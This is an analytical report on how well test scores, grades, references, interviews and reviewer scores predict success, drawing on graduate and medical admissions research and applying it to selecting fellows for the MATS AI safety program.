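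In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programs, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of the 72 respondents, a master's for another 40%, and a PhD for 20%. Applicants clearly don't need a doctorate to get in, but the survey can't show whether having one helps, because it doesn't give the share of applicants who had one. It also doesn't report whether alumni with doctorates did better afterward.

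Most of what we know about academic credentials therefore comes from PhD programs and medical training.

### Test scores and grades in PhD programs

Many American graduate programs have required the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which has a general test with verbal and quantitative sections and separate tests in subjects such as physics. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) is the largest summary of the older evidence and covers 82,659 students. The table gives the average observed correlation for each signal, with the corrected correlation in brackets.

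| Outcome | GRE quantitative | GRE subject test | Undergraduate grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.21 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.28 (0.30) |
| Faculty ratings | 0.25 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.35) |
| Finishing the degree | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.39) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Papers written | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.21) | No data |
| Citations | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.24) | No data |

The corrections make the biggest difference for faculty ratings, where Kuncel and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.52. With the newer estimate of 0.65, the quantitative section's figure of 0.47 would fall to a little over 0.4. Kuncel and colleagues corrected test scores for range restriction but not undergraduate grades, so the bracketed figures make grades look worse by comparison.

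Subject tests were the best predictor of every outcome in the table. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that this is because students who already know the field have a head start, or because high scores also reflect an interest in the subject that helps students persist. The evidence on research output is much weaker than the evidence on grades, because all the citation data and most of the data on papers came from a single 1966 report on applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships.

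Even a small correlation can be useful to a very selective program. Kuncel and colleagues give the example of a program that admits one applicant in ten and counts anyone above average as a success. Choosing at random would give a success rate of 50%, and choosing by a signal with a correlation of 0.10 would raise it to 57%.

*The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2023) combined 208 studies and found that GRE scores accounted for 2.25% of the variation in outcomes overall and 4% of the variation in graduate grades. The relationships had weakened over time. Its conclusion was more pessimistic than that of the 2001 review, but 4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.20, almost the same as the earlier review's uncorrected figure.

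Feldon and colleagues also report that 61.6% of the results weren't statistically significant, which they wrongly equate with the scores having no predictive value. If every study had 100 students and the true correlation were always 0.15, about two thirds of the results would still not be significant.

### Biomedical students

In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) studied 495 students with full admissions data who entered a biomedical PhD program at Vanderbilt University between 2003 and 2011. GRE scores predicted first-semester grades, but not who passed the qualifying exam, finished the PhD, published more first-author papers or won a grant. An extra third of a point in undergraduate GPA went with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing, but undergraduate grades didn't predict the number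 of first-author papers either.

After the thesis defense, mentors also rated 210 of the students in the study, much as MATS mentors evaluate their participants. The ratings covered ten qualities, including creativity, technical ability and overall promise as a scientist. Test scores, undergraduate grades, earlier degrees, the selectivity of a student's college and demographic details together accounted for about 1% of the variation in the overall rating. Students from more selective colleges got slightly better overall ratings. Those who already had an advanced degree got worse ratings for technical ability and leadership, but only about 5% of the full sample had one, so this result probably depends on about ten people.

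Bridgeman and Cline (2022), in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, objected that nearly all the Vanderbilt students had high scores, so the study can't show how people with low scores would do. Bridgeman works for the company that makes the GRE, but the objection is sound. However, Bridgeman and Cline put too much weight on the fact that no student with three or more papers had scored below 550 on the quantitative section. This is very weak evidence about low scorers, because the average was 693 and the standard deviation 67, so on a bell curve only about 2% of all the students would have scored below 550.

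Bridgeman and Cline also collected data from two selective universities. In chemistry, 30% of students in the bottom quarter on the quantitative section dropped out, compared with 14% in the top quarter. The correlation between quantitative scores and dropping out was only −0.18, so a correlation that looks weak can still matter in practice. In electrical and computer engineering, the dropout rates were 37% and 24%, but the difference was just short of statistically significant.

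Other studies of dropout point the opposite way. Bridgeman and Cline discuss *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, in which men who left science and engineering PhDs had averaged 742 on the quantitative section and those who finished had averaged 723. Bridgeman later worked on another analysis of who persists to a PhD. Frontiers in Education's *Insights in assessment, testing, and applied measurement 2022* (2024) reports that, in this analysis, persistence rose with verbal and writing scores but fell with quantitative scores. The average odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

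The best way to find out how students with low GRE scores perform is to admit some. Vanderbilt did this through a separate program for underrepresented students. The program's admissions committee ignored GRE scores and relied mainly on letters, personal statements and interviews. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports on 32 students with scores from the 1st to the 91st percentile. By the time of the study, 28 had earned PhDs. They had published a median of 5.5 papers, compared with 5 for students admitted in the usual way over the same period.

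That is encouraging for anyone who wants to admit people without looking at test scores, but it is weaker evidence that the scores carry no information. Sealy and colleagues say their data can rule out even mild relationships, but the figures don't support this, and 28 people are too few to settle the question. Students whose quantitative scores were 20 percentile points higher published about 15% more papers, with an interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. By the same model, a student at the 80th percentile would publish about 50% more papers than one at the 20th, with an interval from 14% fewer to 2.7 times as many.

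### Doctors and doctor-scientists

MD-PhD programs train people as both doctors and scientists. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 4,659 graduates of 80 such programs, along with more detailed records for 593 people at two universities. The possible predictors were undergraduate grades, Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) scores, the time between college and the program, and demographic details. None of these, alone or together, predicted who finished quickly, who later worked in a research-oriented workplace or who spent at least half their time on research. In the smaller group, these measures also didn't predict how many papers people published during the PhD.

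Unlike MATS, Brass and colleagues tested their models on people whose data they hadn't used to build them. They also compared only people in the top and bottom fifths for grades or MCAT scores, which should make a real difference easier to see, and still couldn't predict where people worked or how much research they did. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes* also found that MCAT scores didn't predict publications or first jobs among Vanderbilt's MD-PhD students.

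These results are better evidence against strong prediction than against weak prediction. Brass and colleagues treated an AUC of 0.70 as the minimum for acceptable accuracy. A predictor with an AUC of 0.65 would fail that standard but could still help a selective program. That AUC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 if half of a group succeeds and scores follow a bell curve. The national data also left out people who never graduated.

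Brass and colleagues think the MCAT works more like a minimum requirement. Among medical students with middling test scores and undergraduate grades just below 3.0, 93% graduate within five years, compared with 97% of those near the top on both measures.

Studies of residents (doctors in specialist training) have found much the same. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues used data from five emergency medicine programs, with complete records for 213 residents. They compared 12 factors, including licensing exam scores, medical school grades and advanced degrees, with 23 ratings at the end of the first year. About 14 of these 276 comparisons should reach the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Only three did, and all three effects were small. One linked having an advanced degree to slightly worse communication with patients, but it was no longer statistically significant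 after correction for the number of comparisons.

Golden and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Internal Medicine Residency Applicant Characteristics and Performance on ACGME Milestones*, studied 198 residents at Northwestern University. Average grades across all the main clinical rotations predicted the residents' first-year ratings, but licensing exam scores and the grade for internal medicine, their own field, did not. This makes sense because luck affects an average less than a single grade. The confidence interval for the rating difference associated with a gap of 50 percentile points in average grades runs from about 0.05 to 0.5 points, and half a point is about one standard deviation.

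Residents from the top 20 medical schools scored 0.23 points higher than those from schools that were unranked or ranked below 60th. They didn't score significantly higher than residents from schools ranked 41st to 60th, so prestige seems to be a rough guide at best.

### The dispute over physics students

A dispute over physics PhDs shows how the choice of statistical model can hide a signal's value. Miller and colleagues (2019) studied more than 3,600 students who started physics PhDs at American universities between 2000 and 2010. To predict who finished, their model used undergraduate grades, GRE scores, demographic details and whether the student's program ranked in the top, middle or bottom third. Undergraduate grades significantly predicted completion in all four groups analyzed, and quantitative GRE scores did so in two. The researchers concluded that students with below-average test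 scores were no less likely to finish, and that the usual criteria kept underrepresented groups out without predicting success.

Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, argued that the model had obscured a real effect. His first objection was that it treated the quantitative and physics tests as separate predictors, although their scores had a correlation of 0.55. He compared this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Neither size looks significant when both are in the model, because they are nearly the same, but it would be a mistake to drop both.

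Weissman used the published estimates to combine the two tests into one score. The combined effect was about 4.5 times its standard error, far beyond any usual threshold for significance. Among American students, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the combined score roughly doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise a 60% chance to about 75%. Undergraduate grades had a slightly smaller effect over the same range, though Weissman adds that none of the predictors is very powerful.

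Second, he objected to including program rank. An admissions committee doesn't know where an applicant will end up, so it needs to know how well scores predict success across all programs. Suppose that finishing depends equally on test scores and research experience, and that programs sort students perfectly by the total. Everyone in a program then has the same chance of finishing, because those with lower scores have more research experience. Test scores would therefore predict nothing within each program, even though they predict a good deal across all programs.

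Whether this happened in physics depends on why students at higher-ranked programs were more likely to finish. Miller and colleagues were right to adjust for rank if those programs make it easier to finish, but if they only attract students with better research experience and references, which the data didn't include, the adjustment hides part of the tests' value. Weissman favored the second explanation. He pointed out that in the model, minority students had surprisingly poor chances of finishing, even compared with other students who had the same scores and grades. He argued that this gap could be a side effect of adjusting for rank if programs had made an effort to admit minority students, and predicted that it would shrink once rank was removed from the model.

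Weissman also pointed to a 1993 study of a psychology program that hadn't used GRE scores to choose students. The scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses such as statistics, much higher than in programs that select on the GRE. But GRE scores predict performance in courses better than they predict performance in research.

Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2021), in *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA*, reanalyzed data on 1,955 American students. They found that undergraduate grades were the only significant predictor of finishing the degree, because they predicted graduate grades, which in turn predicted finishing. Physics GRE scores weakly predicted graduate grades. Correlation between the test scores barely increased the uncertainty in the estimates.

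They are right that the inflation is small, since a correlation of 0.55 between two predictors makes each standard error only about 20% larger. But this doesn't answer Weissman's point, because two tests can each fall short of significance even when they are clearly significant together. A committee deciding whether to require any tests needs the result for both combined. The later paper is better evidence for Miller's side on program rank. Most of its analysis left rank out, and neither test became a significant predictor of finishing, though the sample was much smaller.

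In the physics data, test scores probably have a modest effect on whether students finish, about as large as that of undergraduate grades. It is harder to say how much larger the effect would be without selection in admissions, because nobody recorded the students' research experience or references. The missing records also make it hard to judge whether the tests are fair. The median woman scored 18 percentile points below the median man on the physics GRE, yet men and women did equally well in graduate courses. The test may underpredict women's performance, or women with lower scores may have needed otherwise stronger applications to get in.

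Undergraduate grades predict success more consistently in these studies, but not always. *Undergraduate GPA does not predict success in PhD programs* reports no relationship for master's students from two minority-serving institutions. The paper argues in its introduction that grades can reflect whether someone had to work or care for family while studying.

### What carries over to a three-month fellowship

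GRE scores are most consistently linked to later grades, which matter little in a three-month fellowship built around a research project. Evidence on finishing a PhD also applies poorly to such a fellowship. Bridgeman and Cline cite a survey in which people who left graduate school mostly gave family, work, money or a change of interests as their reasons, and these have far less time to arise in three months.

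Faculty ratings are the closest match to the outcome MATS measures. Kuncel and colleagues found observed correlations of about 0.25 between GRE scores and these ratings, while the Vanderbilt study found almost no link between GRE scores and overall ratings. *The validity of the graduate record examination* (2010) found that GRE scores predict faculty ratings about as well for master's students as for doctoral students, so program length may not matter much. A reasonable guess is that, among fellows, scores on a general reasoning test would have a correlation between 0 and 0.25 with the outcome MATS measures.

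MATS now gives all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, so it will soon be able to check whether scores correlate with fellows' ratings. If the true correlation among fellows is 0.20, MATS would need about 195 fellows with both a score and a rating for an 80% chance of detecting it. Two cohorts of 120 would be enough if most of the records were complete.

The success of subject tests suggests a test of machine learning or AI safety knowledge might do better than a general one. But the GRE studies mostly follow people who stay in one field, while fellowships attract physicists, software engineers and policy officials. For someone who has just switched fields, a knowledge test mainly measures how long ago she switched. Kuncel and colleagues recommend the general tests for such people. Grades are also hard to compare across these backgrounds, because a program would have to weigh an average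 from a physics degree in India against one from a philosophy degree in England.

None of this research shows whether a person with a doctorate makes a better fellow than one with a bachelor's degree. The studies of graduate students follow people who are still working toward a degree, and the residents were treating patients. MATS's own data may never show it, because if streams admit an undergraduate only when she seems as promising as the PhD graduates they admit, the two groups should get similar ratings, even if applicants with PhDs are much stronger on average.

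The physics dispute also bears on how to analyze fellowship data. Comparing only fellows in the same stream removes differences in how strictly mentors rate, but it may hide the value of grades and test scores. Streams differ in selectivity, just as physics programs do, and a fellow with weak grades in a very selective stream probably had other strengths. MATS could run the analysis both within streams and across them and see how much the results differ.

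## References and the judgments of referees

References could contain information that the rest of an application lacks. A referee may have watched an applicant do research for a year, including the weeks when nothing worked, while a test lasts only a few hours. A program learns from references who will vouch for an applicant, what that person says about her, and sometimes how she compares with others the referee has supervised. Of these, MATS has analyzed only who the referees are.

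### Who the referee is

Applicants for MATS cohort 10.0 could name up to two referees, whom an AI system sorted by type. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, also from MATS, makes a similar comparison of mentors' ratings for 86 fellows in cohort 9.0.

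| Type of referee | 10.0 applicants with one | Ranked, with | Ranked, without | 9.0 fellows with one | Difference in mentors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 32 | +0.33 |
| Academic, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 40 | −0.49 |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 21 | −0.33 |
| Academic, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 9 | +0.52 |
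| Academic, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10 | 0.00 |
| Government or policy | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 5 | −0.15 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 5 | −0.31 |

The 7.2% figure exaggerates the first gap because it includes 412 applicants with no reference on record, many of whom had dropped out of the process early. Without them, the figure is 8.9%. Among empirical applicants who reached Stage 3, having an AI safety referee predicted being ranked with an AUC of only 0.57. For a yes-or-no signal, that means ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have such a referee. Streams could also read the references before ranking applicants, so a familiar referee's name may have influenced their rankings.

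The evidence on performance is weaker. In 9.0, the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee were rated 0.33 points higher than the other 54, while fellows with an academic machine learning referee were rated 0.49 points lower than the rest. A rough calculation from the spread of ratings gives a 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.8 for the first difference and about −1 to just below 0 for the second. The second is barely significant on its own, and with seven types of referee to compare, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. The two results are also related, because each applicant could name only two referees, and choosing a professor left less room for someone from an AI safety organization.

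MATS then checked whether having an AI safety referee helped predict mentors' ratings beyond the scores its own reviewers had given. Among 59 fellows, those scores accounted for 18.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding referee type did not change that figure. MATS suggests that the reviewers had already picked up the same information, since one of their scores was for AI safety motivation, but referee type may also have carried no information. With so few fellows, the result is still compatible with a modest effect, a correlation of up to about 0.27 among fellows with the same reviewers' scores.

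Even a solid link between referee type and mentor ratings would be hard to interpret. People who have worked at an AI safety organization have usually been through its selection process and gained relevant experience, so having a referee from one could reflect ability. But they have also had more chances to meet the people who run streams, and they have a head start on safety knowledge and mission alignment, which make up half of a mentor's rating. MATS could partly separate these explanations by checking whether referee types predict ratings for research execution alone. Being known does seem to matter in this field. In the voluntary alumni survey, respondents most often credited MATS with connections and a stronger résumé, rather than new skills.

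MATS recommended drawing reviewers' attention to AI safety referees in cohort 11.0. In its overview, MATS lists the link between these referees and applicants' rankings among its most robust findings, but also warns against reading too much into the analysis of references and mentors' ratings. The warning seems more justified than the claim of robustness. Following the recommendation would strengthen the link whether or not having such a referee predicts later success.

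### What referees say

None of these results show whether what the referees wrote predicted later success. MATS could compare the answers on its reference forms with mentors' later ratings, but it hasn't published such a comparison. The best evidence comes from universities.

*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined studies of how well letters predict grades, performance ratings, degree completion and research output. The correlations were generally positive but weak. According to a psychologist's commentary, NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), letters added little predictive information to test scores and grades, except a small amount about who finishes a graduate degree. Most of the analyses drew on only five or six studies, and none on more than 16. The studies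 also had to turn the letters into numbers, and a committee that reads letters for a general impression may learn less from them.

*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) found more encouraging results among 280 students who started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill between 2008 and 2010. Students who published a lot and those who published little had similar test scores, undergraduate grades, months of research experience and interview ratings, but referees had rated the first group more highly. Each applicant's three referees each wrote a letter and chose a label from "Exceptional" (scored as 1) to "Below Average" (scored as 5). The 78 students with the best average ratings wrote 1.9 first-author papers each during their PhDs, while the 100 students with averages of 2 or worse wrote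 about 1.1. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.2.

That result is less secure than it looks. Students with three or more first-author papers had significantly better ratings than students who had only been co-authors, but not significantly better than students with no papers. Ratings also had no significant link with whether or how quickly students finished the PhD, although the meta-analysis found letters most useful for predicting degree completion. The sample included only admitted students, which could have hidden a stronger relationship. Hall and colleagues also analyzed the referees' ratings rather than the text of the letters, so their study supports asking for a rating more than asking for a letter.

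*Predicting Trainee Therapists' Abilities with Letters of Recommendation Part 1* (Hoffman, Jarrard and colleagues, 2021) found no link between referees' ratings of 45 trainee therapists and how the trainees' first clients rated the therapy. Nearly all the referees' ratings were high, and such small variation makes a link harder to detect. A study of 45 people would also usually miss a correlation of 0.2.

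### How referees compare people

Applicants choose their own referees, and few people agree to write a reference for someone they think is weak. Praise is therefore common, and by itself it is poor evidence of ability. Hall and colleagues suggest that referees will write a positive letter for anyone above average but save the top rating for the few who stand out.

*What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) compared letters for 27 students from the top and 27 from the bottom of each of three graduating classes. Very few features of the letters distinguished the two groups, but top students were more likely to have a referee who called them "the best" among their peers and to have a letter from an employer or supervisor. Comparing only the two extremes makes differences look larger than they would be among all students.

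Some referees are much more generous than others. Suppose one professor gives all five of her students 5 out of 5, while another gives his five students 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only the second professor's scores help a program choose among that professor's students. If the program subtracts each referee's average from their scores, all her students get 0 and his best student gets +2. But this treats the two groups as equally good on average, when the first professor may simply have better students.

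*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD program, with about 20,000 references. More than half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group. Both the rating and its distance from the referee's own average predicted whether an applicant went on to a top-ten program. But the method doesn't help with the 69% of referees who wrote only one letter.

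The economists who wrote several letters seemed to be better judges, or at least more discriminating ones. Their ratings rose more steeply with applicants' test scores and with the average opinion of all three referees. They were also better known. Of those who wrote at least five letters, 54% were in the top tenth of a ranking of economists, compared with 12% of those who wrote one.

Bai and colleagues also combined each applicant's ratings and the features of her letters into one score, and checked who later became an assistant professor at a top-ten department. Among applicants from 2013 to 2015, those who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.9 times the odds of getting such a job. After adjustment for the rank of the PhD program and an elite undergraduate degree, they had 1.4 times the odds, and test scores no longer had a significant effect. The hiring departments didn't see these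 old references, so the letters couldn't have swayed them directly. But only 52 people got such jobs, and a rough calculation puts the lower end of the confidence interval for the 1.4 just above 1, which would mean almost no effect.

Who the referee was mattered more for admission than for later success. Applicants whose three referees had all written several letters had 4.6 times the odds of admission to a top-ten program as applicants with no such referee, even when their test and reference scores were the same. Their advantage in getting a top-ten job was smaller, and was no longer significant after adjusting for those scores. MATS's results for AI safety referees look similar, with a clear link to selection and an uncertain link to performance.

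### Bias and the effects of the letters themselves

Relying on references can disadvantage people who don't know the right referees. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of selection methods, raises the question of who gets strong recommendations from important people in the field. It also notes that there is little systematic research on whether letters are fair, and suggests that a more standardized format might make them more accurate.

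Referees may also treat groups differently. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) analyzed 6,362 letters for 2,227 people who were finishing PhDs and applying to a large American research institution. Nearly 15% of letters for white candidates recommended them to a top department. The rate for Asian candidates was 4.5 to 6 percentage points lower after adjustment for field and PhD program, and the rate for women was about 1.5 points lower than for men. Evidence from other fields is mixed. For example, one study that Hirtle and Kovner cite found that women applying to master's programs in data and computer science received longer and more positive letters.

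If referees underrate a group, its members should later do better than other people with equally strong letters. Women were more likely than men with similar letters to get a job at a top-20 department, but they published fewer papers in leading journals. Asian candidates did worse on both measures. These results don't show that the referees were fair, because employers and journals may share their biases.

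Letters can also help cause the success they seem to predict. In the same data, a top recommendation was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of starting at a top-20 department, when the average chance was 6%. To test whether the letters themselves mattered, Hirtle and Kovner used the fact that some referees consistently write stronger letters than others. Candidates with generous referees did better, and Hirtle and Kovner interpret this as a direct effect of the letters. However, a professor who has had several excellent students will also look generous, so part of the effect may reflect the students' ability.

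The same problem could arise at MATS. A mentor who has read a glowing reference for a fellow may give her a better project or more attention, or may remember the praise when rating her. References would then predict ratings even if the referees had no special insight.

### What AI safety employers believe

Employers in AI safety trust references far more than the research on letters justifies. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the dominant signal in hiring is having worked with the candidate directly, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. The interviewees put this ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications, because senior researchers have little time to supervise and a bad hire is costly. They saw little value in ordinary academic references ("every professor says their students are brilliant") but gave a lot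 of weight to references from AI safety researchers whose standards they knew. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey with a somewhat different emphasis. Respondents strongly advised job seekers to publish their work where employers can see it, as well as to get to know people.

The employers' preference for trusted references is plausible, since months of working together reveal much more than an interview does. But their confidence isn't evidence that references predict success. Suppose an organization hires 20 people with trusted references and 16 do well. It may conclude that references are a good guide. But if 16 of 20 rejected applicants without such references would also have done well, the references made no difference, and the organization would never find out. Streams at MATS also favored high coding scores, which didn't predict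 mentors' ratings. MATS describes its findings as interview impressions rather than a quantitative study. It also has a stake in them, since a mentor's endorsement is one of the benefits it offers fellows.

Interviewees suggested that fellows leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication, independence and similar qualities. If all mentors answered the same questions on the same scale, MATS could test the employers' belief by checking whether fellows with better evaluations did better in their next jobs, and whether some mentors' evaluations predicted this more accurately than others'. Employers who talk about "calibrated" references assume they already know which referees are accurate.

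A fair test of the evaluations couldn't count getting hired as success, because employers who read them would prefer people with good ones. Ratings from a new manager a year later would be better, ideally from one who hadn't read the evaluation. Mentors would also have a reason to exaggerate if their evaluations could affect their fellows' careers. MATS could check for this by asking them for a second, confidential rating and comparing the two. Some interviewees thought that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision, so even an honest mentor may not know.

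It would also take years to learn how strict each mentor is. MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so many mentors would have only one or two fellows to compare. Asking each mentor how a fellow ranks among everyone they have ever supervised would provide some of that information sooner.

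## Interview ratings and reviewers' scores

Interviewers and application reviewers know applicants far less well than referees do, but they see many applicants and can hold them all to the same standard. Their scores are also usually direct predictions of how well someone would do in the program, whereas a coding test measures coding skill. These predictions should be easy to check, but no AI safety program appears to have published a comparison of its interview ratings with fellows' later research.

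MATS recorded who was invited to an interview, but its analyses include no interview ratings. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants, although all score applicants and keep their contact details.

For its 2023 fellowship, ERA invited 80 applicants to a half-hour interview, asked everyone in a subject area the same questions, and counted the interview for three eighths of the final score. The interviews changed the order of applicants considerably, so ERA concluded that they weren't redundant. But random scores would also have changed the order, and ERA didn't report whether people who interviewed well went on to do better research.

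Agreement between interviewers doesn't prove that their ratings measure ability. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, gave applicants two interviews and two test tasks in 2019. Scores on the two interviews correlated at 0.62, but interview scores correlated with task scores at only about 0.2. The interviewers may have noticed a real ability that the tasks didn't measure, or they may both have liked confident speakers.

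The closest thing to a test of first impressions in AI safety comes from an anonymous senior researcher quoted in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023). The researcher listed 60 junior people from past meetings, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 on a 10-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, their correlation was about 0.35; if it was 1.0, the correlation was 0.06. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The first impressions may have been even less accurate than these figures suggest, because the researcher already knew how people had turned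 out and could easily have misremembered predicting it.

### Two student courses

The two closest studies that followed up on interviews come from student groups at Yale and the London School of Economics (LSE), which ran introductory courses on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Fellows read and discuss ideas but don't do research, so the results are only loosely relevant to a program like MATS.

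At Yale, interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the group admitted roughly the top 15 each term. The organizers began to doubt the scores when a few people who had barely got in became some of the most engaged members. They then ranked each term's fellows by later engagement, with becoming president of the group at the top, attending a few events lower down, and dropping out of the course at the bottom.

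| Term | People interviewed | Correlation of interview score with engagement (ρ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Each interval is wide enough that the interview could be very good at predicting success or could make selection worse. Assuming 15 fellows in each of the four terms, the pooled correlation is about −0.05, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.23.

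When the organizers published these results, several readers objected that the data covered only people with high interview scores. One compared these people to professional basketball players, among whom taller players don't earn much more than shorter ones, even though teams are right to prefer tall people. The organizers replied that in the two spring terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed.

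Even if a group admits the top 15 of 22 people on a single score, the scores of those admitted will be about 30% less spread out than the scores of everyone interviewed. Correcting for this would raise the top of the pooled interval only from 0.23 to about 0.32. The interviews at Yale could have been modestly useful, but they probably weren't very accurate.

Readers also suggested measuring engagement among the people Yale had rejected. The organizers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved, and all three had reapplied and taken the course. Rejection may discourage people, and the course itself may make people more engaged, so comparing fellows with rejected applicants would overstate how well the interviewers predicted engagement.

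The organizers decided that scoring interviews took a lot of time, could be biased and had no evidence to support it, so they planned to admit everyone above a basic standard. This was sensible for a group that had just found enough volunteers to lead more discussions, but it would be less practical for a research program that has to choose among 20 applicants per place.

The LSE group, which rejected about 60% of its applicants, ran a similar analysis and got a more encouraging result. It interviewed applicants online in groups of four to six while a facilitator listened and took notes. Applicants discussed an article, estimated a quantity such as the number of piano tuners in London, and debated a trade-off, such as whether to save a child from malaria or remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere. The group also scored written applications for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness,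 commitment and understanding of effective altruism.

Among fellows with equal written scores, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the interview later got ratings 0.74 standard deviations higher for their contributions to discussions. None of the written criteria significantly predicted those ratings. The total application score accounted for about 35% of the variation in overall performance, while a regression with fitted weights for the interview and the five written criteria accounted for 69%. Only the interview and prior understanding of effective altruism were significant in that regression, and the group suggested putting close to 100% of the weight on the interview.

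The rise to 69% is probably due to chance. The total score's link with overall performance had an R² of 0.35 but was significant only at the 10% level. An R² that high would normally be significant at the 5% level with as few as 12 people, so the analysis probably included about 10 fellows. With 10 people, six sets of random scores would typically give an R² of about 0.67.

The link between interviews and discussion ratings is more believable, but facilitators provided both scores. A facilitator who liked an applicant's comments in the interview may have remembered them when rating her later. The LSE group thought the interview worked because it closely resembled the course. If so, a research program should watch applicants do some research rather than copy the group discussion.

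Strangely, applicants with higher written scores for open-mindedness and commitment became less involved with the group. One reader suggested these scores might have measured something else, such as willingness to give the expected answer, but with so few people, chance is a simpler explanation.

### Human reviewers and language models at MATS

MATS has better evidence on reviewers of written applications, because its reviewers gave applicants four scores in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares these scores with a simple automated review, in which a language model read the same cohorts' résumés, labeled each skill or topic as familiar, applied or expert, and counted the items at each level. MATS then tested how well the four scores and the three counts accounted for mentors' ratings.

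As with the publication models, some of the fit will be noise, so the comparison needs an adjustment. For n fellows and k predictors:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

The table gives MATS's R² figures, with adjusted R² in brackets. For example, R² for the reviewers in cohort 8.0 was 0.161, with 86 fellows and four predictors, so adjusted R² is 1 − 0.839 × 85/81, or 0.12.

| Predictors | 8.0 (86 fellows) | 9.0 (59 fellows) |
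|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' four scores | 0.16 (0.12) | 0.18 (0.12) |
| Language model's three counts | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.06 (0.01) |
| All seven | 0.20 (0.13) | 0.21 (0.10) |

The reviewers' scores predict mentors' ratings of fellows to some extent. An adjusted R² of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and in both cohorts the unadjusted result is better than chance would usually produce. The counts predicted the ratings about as well as random numbers would, and adding them to the reviewers' scores made no clear difference. It is a little surprising that reviewers did this well from an application, since even the grades MATS gives fellows' research plans are only weakly related to mentors' ratings.

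This doesn't show that people review applications better than language models do. The counts are a crude summary, because a résumé with five "applied" skills could belong to an excellent researcher or to someone who has dabbled in five things. The full rubric for cohort 10.0 turns such evidence into grades, but MATS never ran it on the older applications, and it warns in its overview against trusting the comparison.

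The reviewers also scored motivation. Mentors rate commitment too, so the reviewers may have done better partly because MATS asked them a more relevant question. But their scores probably influenced who got in, which would weaken the correlations among fellows. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the average of the four scores predicted offers in cohort 9.0 with an AUC of 0.72. The counts can't have influenced who got in, because MATS produced them later.

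MATS has suggested running the full rubric on the 8.0 and 9.0 applications, which would be a much fairer test. MATS would need to remove names and paper titles first, because a recent language model may have been trained on text about what some of these fellows went on to do, and could then appear to predict it.

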